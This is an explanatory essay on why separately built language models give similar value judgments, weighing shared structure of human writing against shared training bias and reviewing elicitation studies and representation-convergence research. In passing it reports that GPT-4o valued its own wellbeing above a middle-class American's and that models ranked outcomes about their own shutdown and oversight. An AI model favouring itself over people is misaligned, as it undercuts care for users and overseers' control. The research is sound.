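# Why different AI models have similar values: shared structure or shared bias

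## Model values and the two explanations of their similarity

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous quantity of human writing. Rival companies in several countries build these models separately, but when researchers ask the models which of two outcomes is better, or whether an act is wrong, the answers are often much the same, even on questions that divide people. Researchers disagree about why. One possible explanation is that human writing has a common structure that any capable model learns. Another is that the companies use the same texts and training methods, in which case agreement among several models is little better evidence that an answer is right than the same answer repeated by one model.

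*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) asked each of 18 models 100 times to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the presumptive nominees in the 2024 American presidential race. Sixteen models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba, chose Biden every time. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 chose him 74 times and Stanford University's Alpaca 84 times. The same team also recruited registered voters, with quotas for party, and initial support for the two candidates in this group differed by 0.7 percentage points.

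Those models are old, but a newer test with many more questions gave similar results. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in before an election. One item is a proposal for a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. On a scale where 100 means identical answers, agreement among the leading models of 19 families averaged 92.3, compared with 88.6 among members of parliament from the same party.

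### How developers make a model

Developers begin with pretraining. The model predicts the next word fragment in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. This repeats over hundreds of billions of fragments or more. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in a plausible way. If the text is a moral question, the base model may answer it, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

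Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, have people or other models pick the better of two replies, and reward replies that score well. The developers and the people they hire as judges have to decide what a good reply looks like, so their ideas about politeness, caution and fairness enter the model at this stage.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It saves a lot of work, and it can pass values from one company's model to another's without any human writing in between.

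### What an elicited value is

Researchers mostly infer a model's values from its answers because nobody can read them directly from its internal numbers. A model's elicited values are the preferences or moral judgments it shows when someone questions it or makes it choose. The term applies whatever causes those responses, and whether or not the model cares about anything.

Forced choice is a common method. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, describe two states of the world, for instance that the model receives a pet parrot and that AIs gain the legal right to own property. They ask which one the model would prefer and accept only "A" or "B" as a reply. They put each question both ways round, because the order of the options can sway the answer, and count how often each option wins. From many such pairs, drawn from 500 outcomes, they estimate an average utility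 $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every outcome, such that the probability of the model picking $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

$d$ is the gap between the two averages, scaled by how much the utilities vary, and the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ converts that gap into a probability. The probability is one half when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as $\mu_x$ rises further above the other average. If the formula predicts the model's choices well, the choices are coherent, meaning the model chooses as though it were following a single ranking. Researchers can then compare two models by comparing their lists of utilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that these lists grow more similar as models become more capable.

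In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks, such as converting five numbers to Roman numerals or converting ten. The models then had to do the task they chose, because a model that only answers "A" or "B" doesn't have to act on its choice. The researchers define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them set aside questions about consciousness.

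All these methods share a weakness, because their results may depend on how the question is asked. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts shifted when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared eight models on 15 outcomes using five instruments, or ways of eliciting a preference. It found that 87.6 per cent of the signal that distinguished one model from another depended on the instrument. This figure concerns differences between models, so it doesn't directly undermine findings of agreement. But it does mean that two models that match on one questionnaire may differ on another, and that some matching answers could be a shared reaction to a question's format.

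### Shared structure and shared bias

Different AI models may have similar values because learning from any large, varied body of human data leads to those values (shared structure), or because developers built the models with the same particular texts, datasets and training habits (shared bias).

Both explanations attribute the similarity to training data, so pointing to the data doesn't decide between them. The measurements by Mazeika and colleagues, for example, fit either one. They suspect that overlapping pretraining data makes the utilities of large models converge, and they grant that one could call this "training data bias". In the same passage, they compare the convergence to the way large models come to represent facts alike, which sounds much more like shared structure.

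Suppose other developers had collected a different sample of human writing, as large and varied as today's but with little overlap, and had turned their base models into assistants according to their own notions of a good reply. The two accounts differ on whether the resulting models would have the same elicited values as ours. They would if the shared structure account is right, but only by luck if the shared bias account is right.

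This test changes both the texts and the developers' habits, and a value might survive one change but not the other. The new sample also has to be as rich as the original. A model trained only on tax law would probably give odd moral answers, but that wouldn't be evidence against shared structure. However, defenders of the shared-structure account could use this requirement to dismiss any corpus that yields different values as too poor to count. To prevent that, researchers would have to set the standard of richness beforehand, such as a minimum number of authors, genres and countries, without looking at the resulting values.

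Similar reasoning applies to research on how models represent facts. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that different networks converge on one picture of the world. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* explains that strong models trained on the same data may resemble each other merely because they are all good at picking up that dataset's quirks. Resemblance between models trained on different data is better evidence for the hypothesis. Nearly all comparisons of values so far involve models whose data overlaps heavily, and choosing developers from different countries doesn't ensure that the data differs. Barmettler takes the agreement of Chinese and Western models, when prompted in German, as a sign that pretraining data isn't the cause, but that inference is weak if companies in both places draw on much the same web.

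In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) come closer to running the experiment. They point out that modern models all descend from the web, directly or through distillation, and ask how much of what researchers know about language models is about human language and culture in general, and how much is about "this one dataset". They trained their model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text published before 1931, and a twin with the same architecture on web text. For post-training, they drew example answers from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks to keep out modern expectations of a chat assistant.

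Talkie's developers only partly succeeded in keeping modern influences out. To make talkie better at following instructions, they used Anthropic's Claude to judge its replies, then trained it further on conversations with Claude. After this process, a smaller version answered in listicles. The date filter also let through some later history, including the United Nations and the division of Germany. So talkie learned from mostly different texts than other models, but its training gave it some of the same habits, and a corpus of old English-language print is less varied than the web.

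There is a hint that the values changed anyway. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., 2026), 240 people guessed how a model would judge situations adapted from old opinion polls, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household. Half guessed talkie's judgments and half guessed those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Apparently, talkie's answers gave people a lower opinion of the past than GPT-5.5's did. This evidence about talkie's values is indirect, and the researchers had picked contested topics. They also warn that no available model differs from talkie only in its cutoff date, because style and capability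 differ too.

### Three sources of agreement

Even if models trained on different texts by different makers agreed with today's models, the source of that agreement would be unclear, because it could reflect two quite different things.

Models' values could be similar because they reflect the world, or reason itself. Any competent learner will find that 17 is a prime number, whatever texts it learned from, and some philosophers think that certain moral truths are like this. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks the broader question of whether most intelligences would converge to broadly similar values given enough time. A value with this origin should appear even in a model trained on the writings of another species.

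The similarity could instead reflect features common to humanity. People everywhere feel pain, raise children who stay helpless for years, and depend on neighbours who might cheat them. These experiences shape almost any large body of human writing, and a model trained on it will pick up their effects. A species with other needs might write differently.

A third possible source of agreement among today's models is that they learn from similar web text and are trained to be similar assistants. Some countries, languages and decades supply far more of the web than others, and most developers aim for a helpful, inoffensive assistant. Values that come from this source would disappear if the training text or the developers' aims changed.

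The shared bias account appeals to this last source. The shared structure account, as defined above, covers both the world and humanity, because it requires only that any rich body of *human* data would suffice. The line between world and humanity is blurry. *an ontology of representations limits of universality*, another essay on LessWrong, argues that models converge on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories". We don't need a sharp line to choose between the two accounts. The distinction matters when someone wants to conclude from the agreement of models that a value is correct, or that an alien would hold it too, since agreement that comes from human nature supports neither conclusion.

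The two accounts are easiest to confuse when a feature is common to humanity, partly because of the word "bias". If every rich human corpus contains a concern for one's own children above other people's, that concern passes the counterfactual test and belongs to shared structure. Measured against reason itself, though, it might also count as a human bias that models learned from their data. A commenter on LessWrong's *convergent abstraction hypothesis* makes the related point that datasets are produced by learners, often human ones. A network trained on human labels therefore learns about the labellers as well as the things they labelled.

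The other part of the trouble is that current evidence looks the same either way. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, took 3,000 requests for advice from the website Reddit. In one, a separated mother objects that her son's father is taking the boy, aged three, to his new partner's house to play on a bouncy castle, without having consulted her. The model picks one of four replies, each standing for a different value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten. Over thousands of questions this yields a profile of how often each value wins. The profiles of five American and five Chinese models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair, while those of individual people correlated at anything from −0.79 to 0.98. (Some of that human spread is noise, since each person answered only about 107 scenarios and most of the models answered the full set of 15,000 questions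 under five different wordings.)

When Huang and colleagues averaged the people together, however, the average profile correlated with that of the models at 0.99. The people were 47 residents of the United States, all born there, the dilemmas came from an English-language website, and two of the ten models had written the replies to choose from. One would expect this result equally if the models had learned the average priorities of humanity or those of Americans who write online. Asking the same models and similar people more questions could not show which they had learned.

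Averaging can't fully explain the similarity. A model that reproduced the opinions of an evenly divided electorate would have picked Biden about half the time. Among the models Potter and colleagues tested, the base version of Mistral AI's Mixtral did so, choosing him in 47 of 100 runs, but after post-training it chose him in all 100. Meta's Llama 3 went from 85 to 100. The base model's 15 votes for Trump all came when the prompt named him first, so they may reflect only sensitivity to order. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 chose Biden all 100 times both before and after post-training. Three pairs are very few, but these models seem to have arrived at the same answer in different ways, Mixtral largely through post-training and Qwen already through pretraining.

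Both explanations can be partly right, and different values may need different explanations. Shared structure could plausibly explain a dislike of needless cruelty, but it is less likely to explain a preference as specific as one between two American politicians of 2024. Both explanations can also apply to a single value, if human writing in general sets its direction and post-training sets its strength.

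Any mixture of the two explanations also has to allow for the many questions on which models disagree. When Barmettler moved from the questionnaire to 48 real Swiss referendums, posed in German, xAI's Grok voted yes on 6 per cent of them and Llama on 65 per cent. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had four models vote on 5,555 resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly. GPT-5 supported nearly all of them, Claude Sonnet frequently abstained, and the Chinese model DeepSeek opposed more resolutions than the other three.

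## How similar the values of different models are

Models agree closely on broad questions about what matters and less closely on detailed ones. Some of the agreement disappears when researchers ask the same question in another form.

### Rankings of outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 models, 18 of them open (anyone can download them) and 5 proprietary. The 500 outcomes they used range from the model receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's to global poverty falling by 10 per cent or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Covering every pair would take 124,750 comparisons per model, so the researchers started with a random selection of pairs and fitted utilities to the answers. They then asked about more pairs, choosing those that seemed close or that included outcomes with few comparisons so far.

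To compare two models, they treat the models' lists of 500 average utilities as vectors $u$ and $v$ and calculate the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two models' lists of utilities is 1 if the lists are proportional, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are proportional with opposite signs. When both lists average zero, it equals the ordinary correlation. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and found that similarity rose with the score. They also grouped each model with the four nearest to it in score and measured how much the utility of each outcome varied within the group. The variation was smaller in groups with higher scores.

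Part of this trend may simply be a fall in noise. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in a quarter of all triplets of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles become rarer as models improve, dropping below 1 per cent for the largest. The utilities of weak models therefore contain more noise, and noise makes any two lists look less alike. A standard formula from psychological testing gives the size of the effect:

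$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two lists, meaning the share of the variance in each that isn't noise. Two models with identical values would correlate at 0.5 if half the variance in each list were noise, and at 0.9 if a tenth were. Measured similarity would therefore rise with capability even if the underlying values had always been equally similar. This weakens the claim that values converge as models improve, but it is no reason to doubt the agreement among the strongest models.

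Measured similarity also depends on which outcomes are compared. Cosine similarity gives most weight to extreme utilities, and almost anyone would put the asteroid near the bottom of the list. Two models could score as similar because they agree on items like that, even if they disagree about much of the middle. Some of the similarity may also come from shared factual beliefs, such as what a carbon tax would do to emissions.

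Politics is a harder test because people disagree about it. Mazeika and colleagues elicited models' utilities for 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and plotted the models alongside more than 30 politicians and party averages. Most models sat close together, and the plot's main dimension ran from left-wing to right-wing. However, Llama 3.3 70B simulated the politicians' answers, so the plot shows only that the models are close together compared with one model's imitations of American politicians.

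Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' values converge because their pretraining data overlaps, but they couldn't test this because they didn't vary the data. Models with higher MMLU scores are usually also larger, trained on more text and given more elaborate post-training, and any of these could contribute to the convergence.

### Choices among tasks and dilemmas

Wang and colleagues looked at more ordinary choices. In one experiment, 20 models chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 180 real questions from the website Quora and 20 "leisure" questions that the researchers added. In another, the models chose between 180 work tasks from nine industries, taken from GDPval, a collection of realistic job assignments. (The researchers cut off each work task after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no way of knowing this when they chose.) They then calculated how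 well the preference rankings of each pair of models correlated. The medians were:

| | Ranking of groups | Ranking of single items |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.79 (ten categories) | 0.63 |
| Work tasks | 0.53 (nine industries) | 0.46 |

All 20 models avoided questions that called for ethical judgments or product recommendations, and most favored explaining concepts. Among work tasks, the models tended to rank professional and technical services highest and real estate lowest, but correlations between several pairs of models were near zero or slightly negative. Models resembled others of similar capability.

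The leisure questions account for part of the 0.79 correlation. The researchers let the models write about any topic, then had Llama 3.3 70B generate questions that would call for such answers. Nearly every model ranked this category first, which is not very surprising because the questions came from the models' own writing. If two models ranked it first and ordered the other nine categories at random, their rankings would still correlate at 0.27 on average.

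The other three figures may be too low. Each question appeared in only 9 comparisons per model, compared with 180 for each category, so the rankings of single items are noisier. Many models also favoured an option because of its position, especially when choosing between work tasks. Llama 3.3 70B preferred the task listed first by odds of 257 to 1, other things being equal. Wang and colleagues correct for this in their scores, but when a model nearly always picks the first task, its choices give little evidence of which tasks it prefers.

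Given more freedom, the models made similar choices in one task and different choices in another. When Wang and colleagues asked them to write about any subject, a labelling model classified 336 of the 400 pieces as contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common themes. When the models instead had free time with a command line and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

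Agreement was much higher among the ten models that Huang and colleagues tested on dilemmas from Reddit, where every pair correlated at 0.99 or more. This figure is based on the replies that models chose in particular situations, although Wang and colleagues cite it as near-perfect consistency in stated values. Huang and colleagues measured stated values separately, with a 40-item questionnaire in which respondents rate how much they resemble the person described in each item. Most pairs correlated above 0.85 on the questionnaire, but Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.70 with the others. The models gave high ratings to independence, concern for all people and nature, and care for those close to them, and low ratings to power, achievement and tradition.

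The figure of 0.99 compares just ten averages per model, one for each value, so two models could choose different replies to many of the questions and still match. Models from rival companies resembled one another far more closely than their questionnaire answers resembled their own advice in the dilemmas. A model's questionnaire profile correlated with its dilemma profile at only 0.32 on average, compared with 0.41 for people.

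Similar choices also don't show that models have similar goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) elicited rankings of outcomes from seven models, and these rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices set aside for testing. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, grant proposal, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who didn't know the promised outcome preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome to work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Work done after a direct plea for effort won 76.8 per cent of its comparisons. So a model may rank outcomes consistently without working harder for those it ranks highest.

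### Agreement tied to the form of the question

The gap between the questionnaire and the dilemmas suggests that models may share a way of responding to each type of question as well as a set of values. Data from *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes.

Its 15 outcomes all concern the model itself, such as shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. One of the five instruments is the forced choice in Mazeika and colleagues' exact wording. Another asks directly for an exchange rate between outcomes, and another asks the model to predict its own next choice. The remaining two are "ramps", in which the model can keep collecting points at a rising cost, given in numbers in one version and in words in the other. The point at which it stops shows how much it minds the cost. Five models (GPT-5.6, Gemini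 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) gave enough usable answers for a full breakdown of the variation in scores:

| What varies | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Ranking that all models share under all instruments | 17.9% |
| Ranking that all models share under one instrument only | 29.7% |
| A model's own ranking, stable across instruments | 2.7% |
| A model's own ranking under one instrument only | 18.6% |
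| Differences between repeats of the same question | 31.1% |

The study's figure of 87.6 per cent for differences between models is 18.6 divided by the sum of 18.6 and 2.7, calculated from the unrounded values. Noise alone can't account for it, because the same calculation never gave more than 44.2 per cent in 200 simulated studies with no instrument effect.

The same calculation for what the models have in common gives 62 per cent (29.7 / (29.7 + 17.9)), so most of the agreement between these five models was specific to one way of asking. That figure could be too high for values in general, because questions about a model's own shutdown may be more sensitive to wording than questions about poverty. It could also be too high because of a mistake in one instrument. Rankings from the ramp in words had a weak negative correlation (−0.29) with those from forced choice, and the study doesn't completely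 rule out that the ramp runs in the wrong direction.

The models agreed fairly well when the study averaged their scores over all five instruments. Correlations between the five models in the table ranged from 0.62 to 0.95, with the highest between GLM and Kimi, both Chinese. Claude Opus 4.8 correlated with Gemini at 0.54 but with DeepSeek at only 0.13. Claude refused 18.4 per cent of the questions and answered exactly zero whenever it gave an exchange rate, so there is less evidence for its profile.

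The study also includes two models that could help separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Research's Hermes share a base model and differ only in post-training. If pretraining fixed the rankings, theirs should match, but they correlated at 0.05, while Llama correlated at 0.60 with DeepSeek and at 0.57 with GPT-5.6. This could mean that post-training can erase nearly all the similarity that a shared base model creates, but it could also come from noise in Hermes's results, because only 37.1 per cent of its answers were usable. More than half were malformed, and many broke off at the length limit. Hermes didn't correlate above 0.26 with any model, as one would expect if its profile were mostly noise. The comparison can't settle much until someone repeats it with a higher length limit.

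Forced choice also turns indifference into a preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs, including truthfulness, privacy and justice, and let them reply that the two were equal or that it depends. Between 48 and 100 per cent of each model's replies were one of these two answers. When researchers remove those options, two models may give the same answer only because they break ties in the same way. Mahajan and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens, but a matching answer shows less about values as the alternatives become more evenly balanced.

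### Open-ended answers and the choice of baseline

Free-text answers avoid forced choices, but their similarity is harder to measure. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a motto for a self-help page. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto word for word, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases to advertise iPhone cases.

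Random pairs of answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests, and Jiang and colleagues describe the comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request will share a topic, a vocabulary and often a length, whoever writes them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* by taking answers from 43 of the original models and comparing pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above roughly 0.7, which is close to the lowest average that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

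Some excess similarity remains. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues sorted answers into ideas. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models were asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each answer compared time to, and found rivers in 90.2 per cent of the original models' answers and weaving in 3.3 per cent. Rivers also appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers from 15 newer models. The models agreed strongly on one idea, but the two-cluster description was wrong.

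Nobody knows whether people would agree less than the models do. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the models' answers could match the way people describe time or cover a narrower range. They tried to collect human answers online, but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A metaphor isn't a value, but the same question arises for preferences between tasks. Wang and colleagues have no human rankings to compare with their 0.79, so it isn't clear whether 20 people would agree more or less than the 20 models did.

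### What survives a change of context

Some of the strangest values in this research are the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues derived for human lives. They elicited utilities for various numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

$N$ is the number of lives, $a_X$ sets how fast utility grows with that number, and $b_X$ is the utility of a single life. Two groups of lives are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. If two countries have the same $a$, then

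$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring any nationality if asked directly.

Because the formula is exponential, small changes in how a model answers can greatly change the value these rates imply for a life. A gap of 2.3 times $a$ between the two utilities is enough for a rate of ten to one, and a further 0.7 times $a$ doubles that rate.

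Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested how much a model's exchange rates between outcomes depend on its task. Five models chose between outcomes while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task, as in earlier studies. There were 50 outcomes, and each model made 122,500 choices. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero and calculated the exchange rate for each pair of outcomes as the ratio of their utilities. For a typical pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For the most unstable 5 per cent of pairs, it was at least 38 times the lowest, averaged over the models, though such a ratio can be huge just because one of the utilities is close to zero. The rate between money and human life, which is less affected by this problem, varied by a factor of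 1.89.

Rankings of similar outcomes also changed. On average, 60.8 per cent of outcomes moved significantly in a model's ranking between at least two contexts. For outcomes about saving lives in different parts of the world, Qwen's rankings in its two least similar contexts correlated at only 0.42. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

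Models can also respond to a context in the same way. Trhlik and colleagues had the same five models compare 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or cooler people. Relative to its own average, every model favoured poorer countries more when writing a video script and richer ones more when it had no task. Their overall leanings still differed. An earlier audit found that GPT-4o-mini favours rich Western countries, but Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned the other way on these matters of taste.

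The broad order of outcomes was much more stable. Across all 50 outcomes, a model's rankings in two different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, which stayed above debt, and the ranking of large events such as a nuclear war or a cure for Alzheimer's disease hardly changed. Mazeika and colleagues found much the same order across different models.

An explanation of why models have similar values must account for the similar way they rank good and bad outcomes. It must also account for their agreement on some political questions that divide people. That agreement is harder to explain by some outcomes being obviously better than others, although nobody has yet tested it across as many contexts and instruments as the ranking. More precise values, such as the number of American lives a model would trade for a Japanese one, vary too much within a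 single model for anyone to say whether different models share them.

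## Why internal representations converge

The claim that capable models arrive at the same values draws on an earlier claim about how they represent the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about that dog are like two shadows of one object, so a network that learns well from photographs and one that learns well from sentences should represent dogs in a similar way.

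The hypothesis is about descriptions, not values, but it provides the most detailed mechanism available for the shared structure account. Other researchers have since tested it and found where it is weak.

### Comparing two networks

A network converts each input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Lining up the vectors of two networks is no use, because the tenth number in one has nothing to do with the tenth number in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compare the similarities that each network assigns to pairs of inputs. If $f(x)$ is the vector for input $x$, the similarity of two inputs is the inner product

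$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The full table of these similarities is the kernel. Two networks represent a set of inputs in the same way if their kernels match, even if every individual number differs.

To score a partial match, Huh and colleagues count shared nearest neighbours. Suppose there are four captioned pictures. A vision model processes the pictures, a language model processes the captions, and for each item we note which other item each model places closest:

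| Item | Closest in the language model | Closest in the vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Husky in snow | Poodle | Wolf |
| Wolf in snow | Husky | Husky |
| Poodle on a sofa | Husky | Cat |
| Cat on a sofa | Poodle | Poodle |

The models agree on the wolf and the cat, so the score is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. Random guessing would score a third on average.

The real test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and the ten nearest neighbours of each, which lowers the chance score to about 0.01. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so Huh and colleagues compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Even so, the score only reached 0.16, so an average item shared fewer than two of its ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining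 mismatch is noise or a real difference.

### Three pressures towards similarity

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons why networks might converge. One is that each additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on brightness, but brightness won't help it name animals or judge distances. Few representations are good enough for thousands of tasks, so networks that can do that many should have similar ones.

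This pressure would exist even if the shared tasks were arbitrary. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes experiments that vary how much models' tasks overlap by labelling the same data in different ways. Later researchers cite the paper as evidence that overlapping datasets and overlapping tasks both cause similarity. If so, companies that train their models for the same jobs would get similar representations whether or not those jobs reveal much about the world.

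Representations also converge because larger networks have more capacity. Small networks may be unable to express the best representation and will each learn a different approximation, while large networks can get close to it. This argument assumes that a single best representation exists and that different training objectives favour nearly the same one.

The last reason is a preference for simple solutions. A large network could fit its training data in a huge number of ways, but networks tend towards simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency strengthens with size. But what counts as simple depends partly on the network's design. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, so some of this preference could come from a design choice that their developers share.

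### What an ideal learner would recover

Huh and colleagues also prove a result about what networks would converge to in a simplified world. This world is a sequence of separate events. Each event has exactly one observation of each kind, such as one picture and one phrase, and each observation belongs to exactly one event. The learner is contrastive: it gets pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best such learner satisfies

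$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

$P(a,b)$ is the probability of observing $a$ and $b$ together, $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are their separate probabilities, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If two events each have a probability of 1 per cent, they would occur together 0.01 per cent of the time by chance. If they actually occur together 0.1 per cent of the time, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3.

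Replacing each event with its picture or its phrase doesn't change how often events occur together. A learner that gets only pictures and one that gets only phrases therefore arrive at the same kernel, apart from the constant.

Colours provide a real example. Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs. Separately, they took the vectors that language models assign to 20 colour words. Each gave a layout of colours close to the one that describes human colour perception.

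The proof's assumptions are strong, since real pictures have many possible captions and captions leave things out. The proof is also limited to contrastive learners. Language models learn by predicting the next token, though Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that predictive learners pick up similar statistics.

The most important assumption for the dispute about shared bias is that observations match events exactly. Newspapers report plane crashes but almost never safe landings. Learners that perfectly recovered which words occur together in newspapers would all associate planes with crashes far more strongly than the actual crash rate warrants. The result therefore establishes convergence on the statistics of the data, which match those of the world only when the data record events in proportion to how often they happen.

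### The limits that the proposers concede

Huh and colleagues list several limits to convergence. One is that networks can't converge fully if their inputs contain different information. For example, a picture can't easily convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which expresses a value. They suggest that the information shared by two kinds of input limits how alike their representations can become. Consistent with this, language and vision models aligned more closely when captions were longer and more detailed.

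Specialised systems may not converge either, since programs that predict protein structures and programs that keep a car in its lane have little need for a common representation. Huh and colleagues also describe a "sociological bias", in which researchers often want systems that reason as people do and favour designs that run well on existing chips. Networks could become alike for these reasons even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. This explanation is close to the shared bias account, and the original experiments don't rule it out.

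### How much convergence survives recalibration

The nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are close to each other. A stricter measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is the cosine similarity of two networks' entire kernels after centring, so it also counts distant pairs. Huh and colleagues preferred the nearest-neighbour score partly because the exact degree of dissimilarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

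*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a network's size can inflate both kinds of score, and that it inflates CKA much more than the other. When vectors are long compared with the number of test items, even unrelated networks get a positive CKA. The longest vectors in this research had eight times as many numbers as there were pictures. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among the pairs is more likely to be high by chance.

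Their correction shuffles the items so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, recomputes the highest score, and repeats this many times. They take a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated data would exceed only 5 per cent of the time and rescale the observed score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

Before this calibration, CKA between language and vision models correlated at 0.86 with the language models' capability. Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other, but they find little evidence that networks converge on the whole arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic representation hypothesis. In *The Platonic Universe*,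 Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues found the same pattern in astronomy. Agreement about neighbours rose with a model's ability to estimate properties of galaxies, but CKA did not.

The correction may go too far. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that $\tau$ depends on the layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the layers that match best. If chance scores grow faster than real similarity, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between model size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration, though neither figure is precise because the test included only three sizes. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested. They regard global convergence as an open question.

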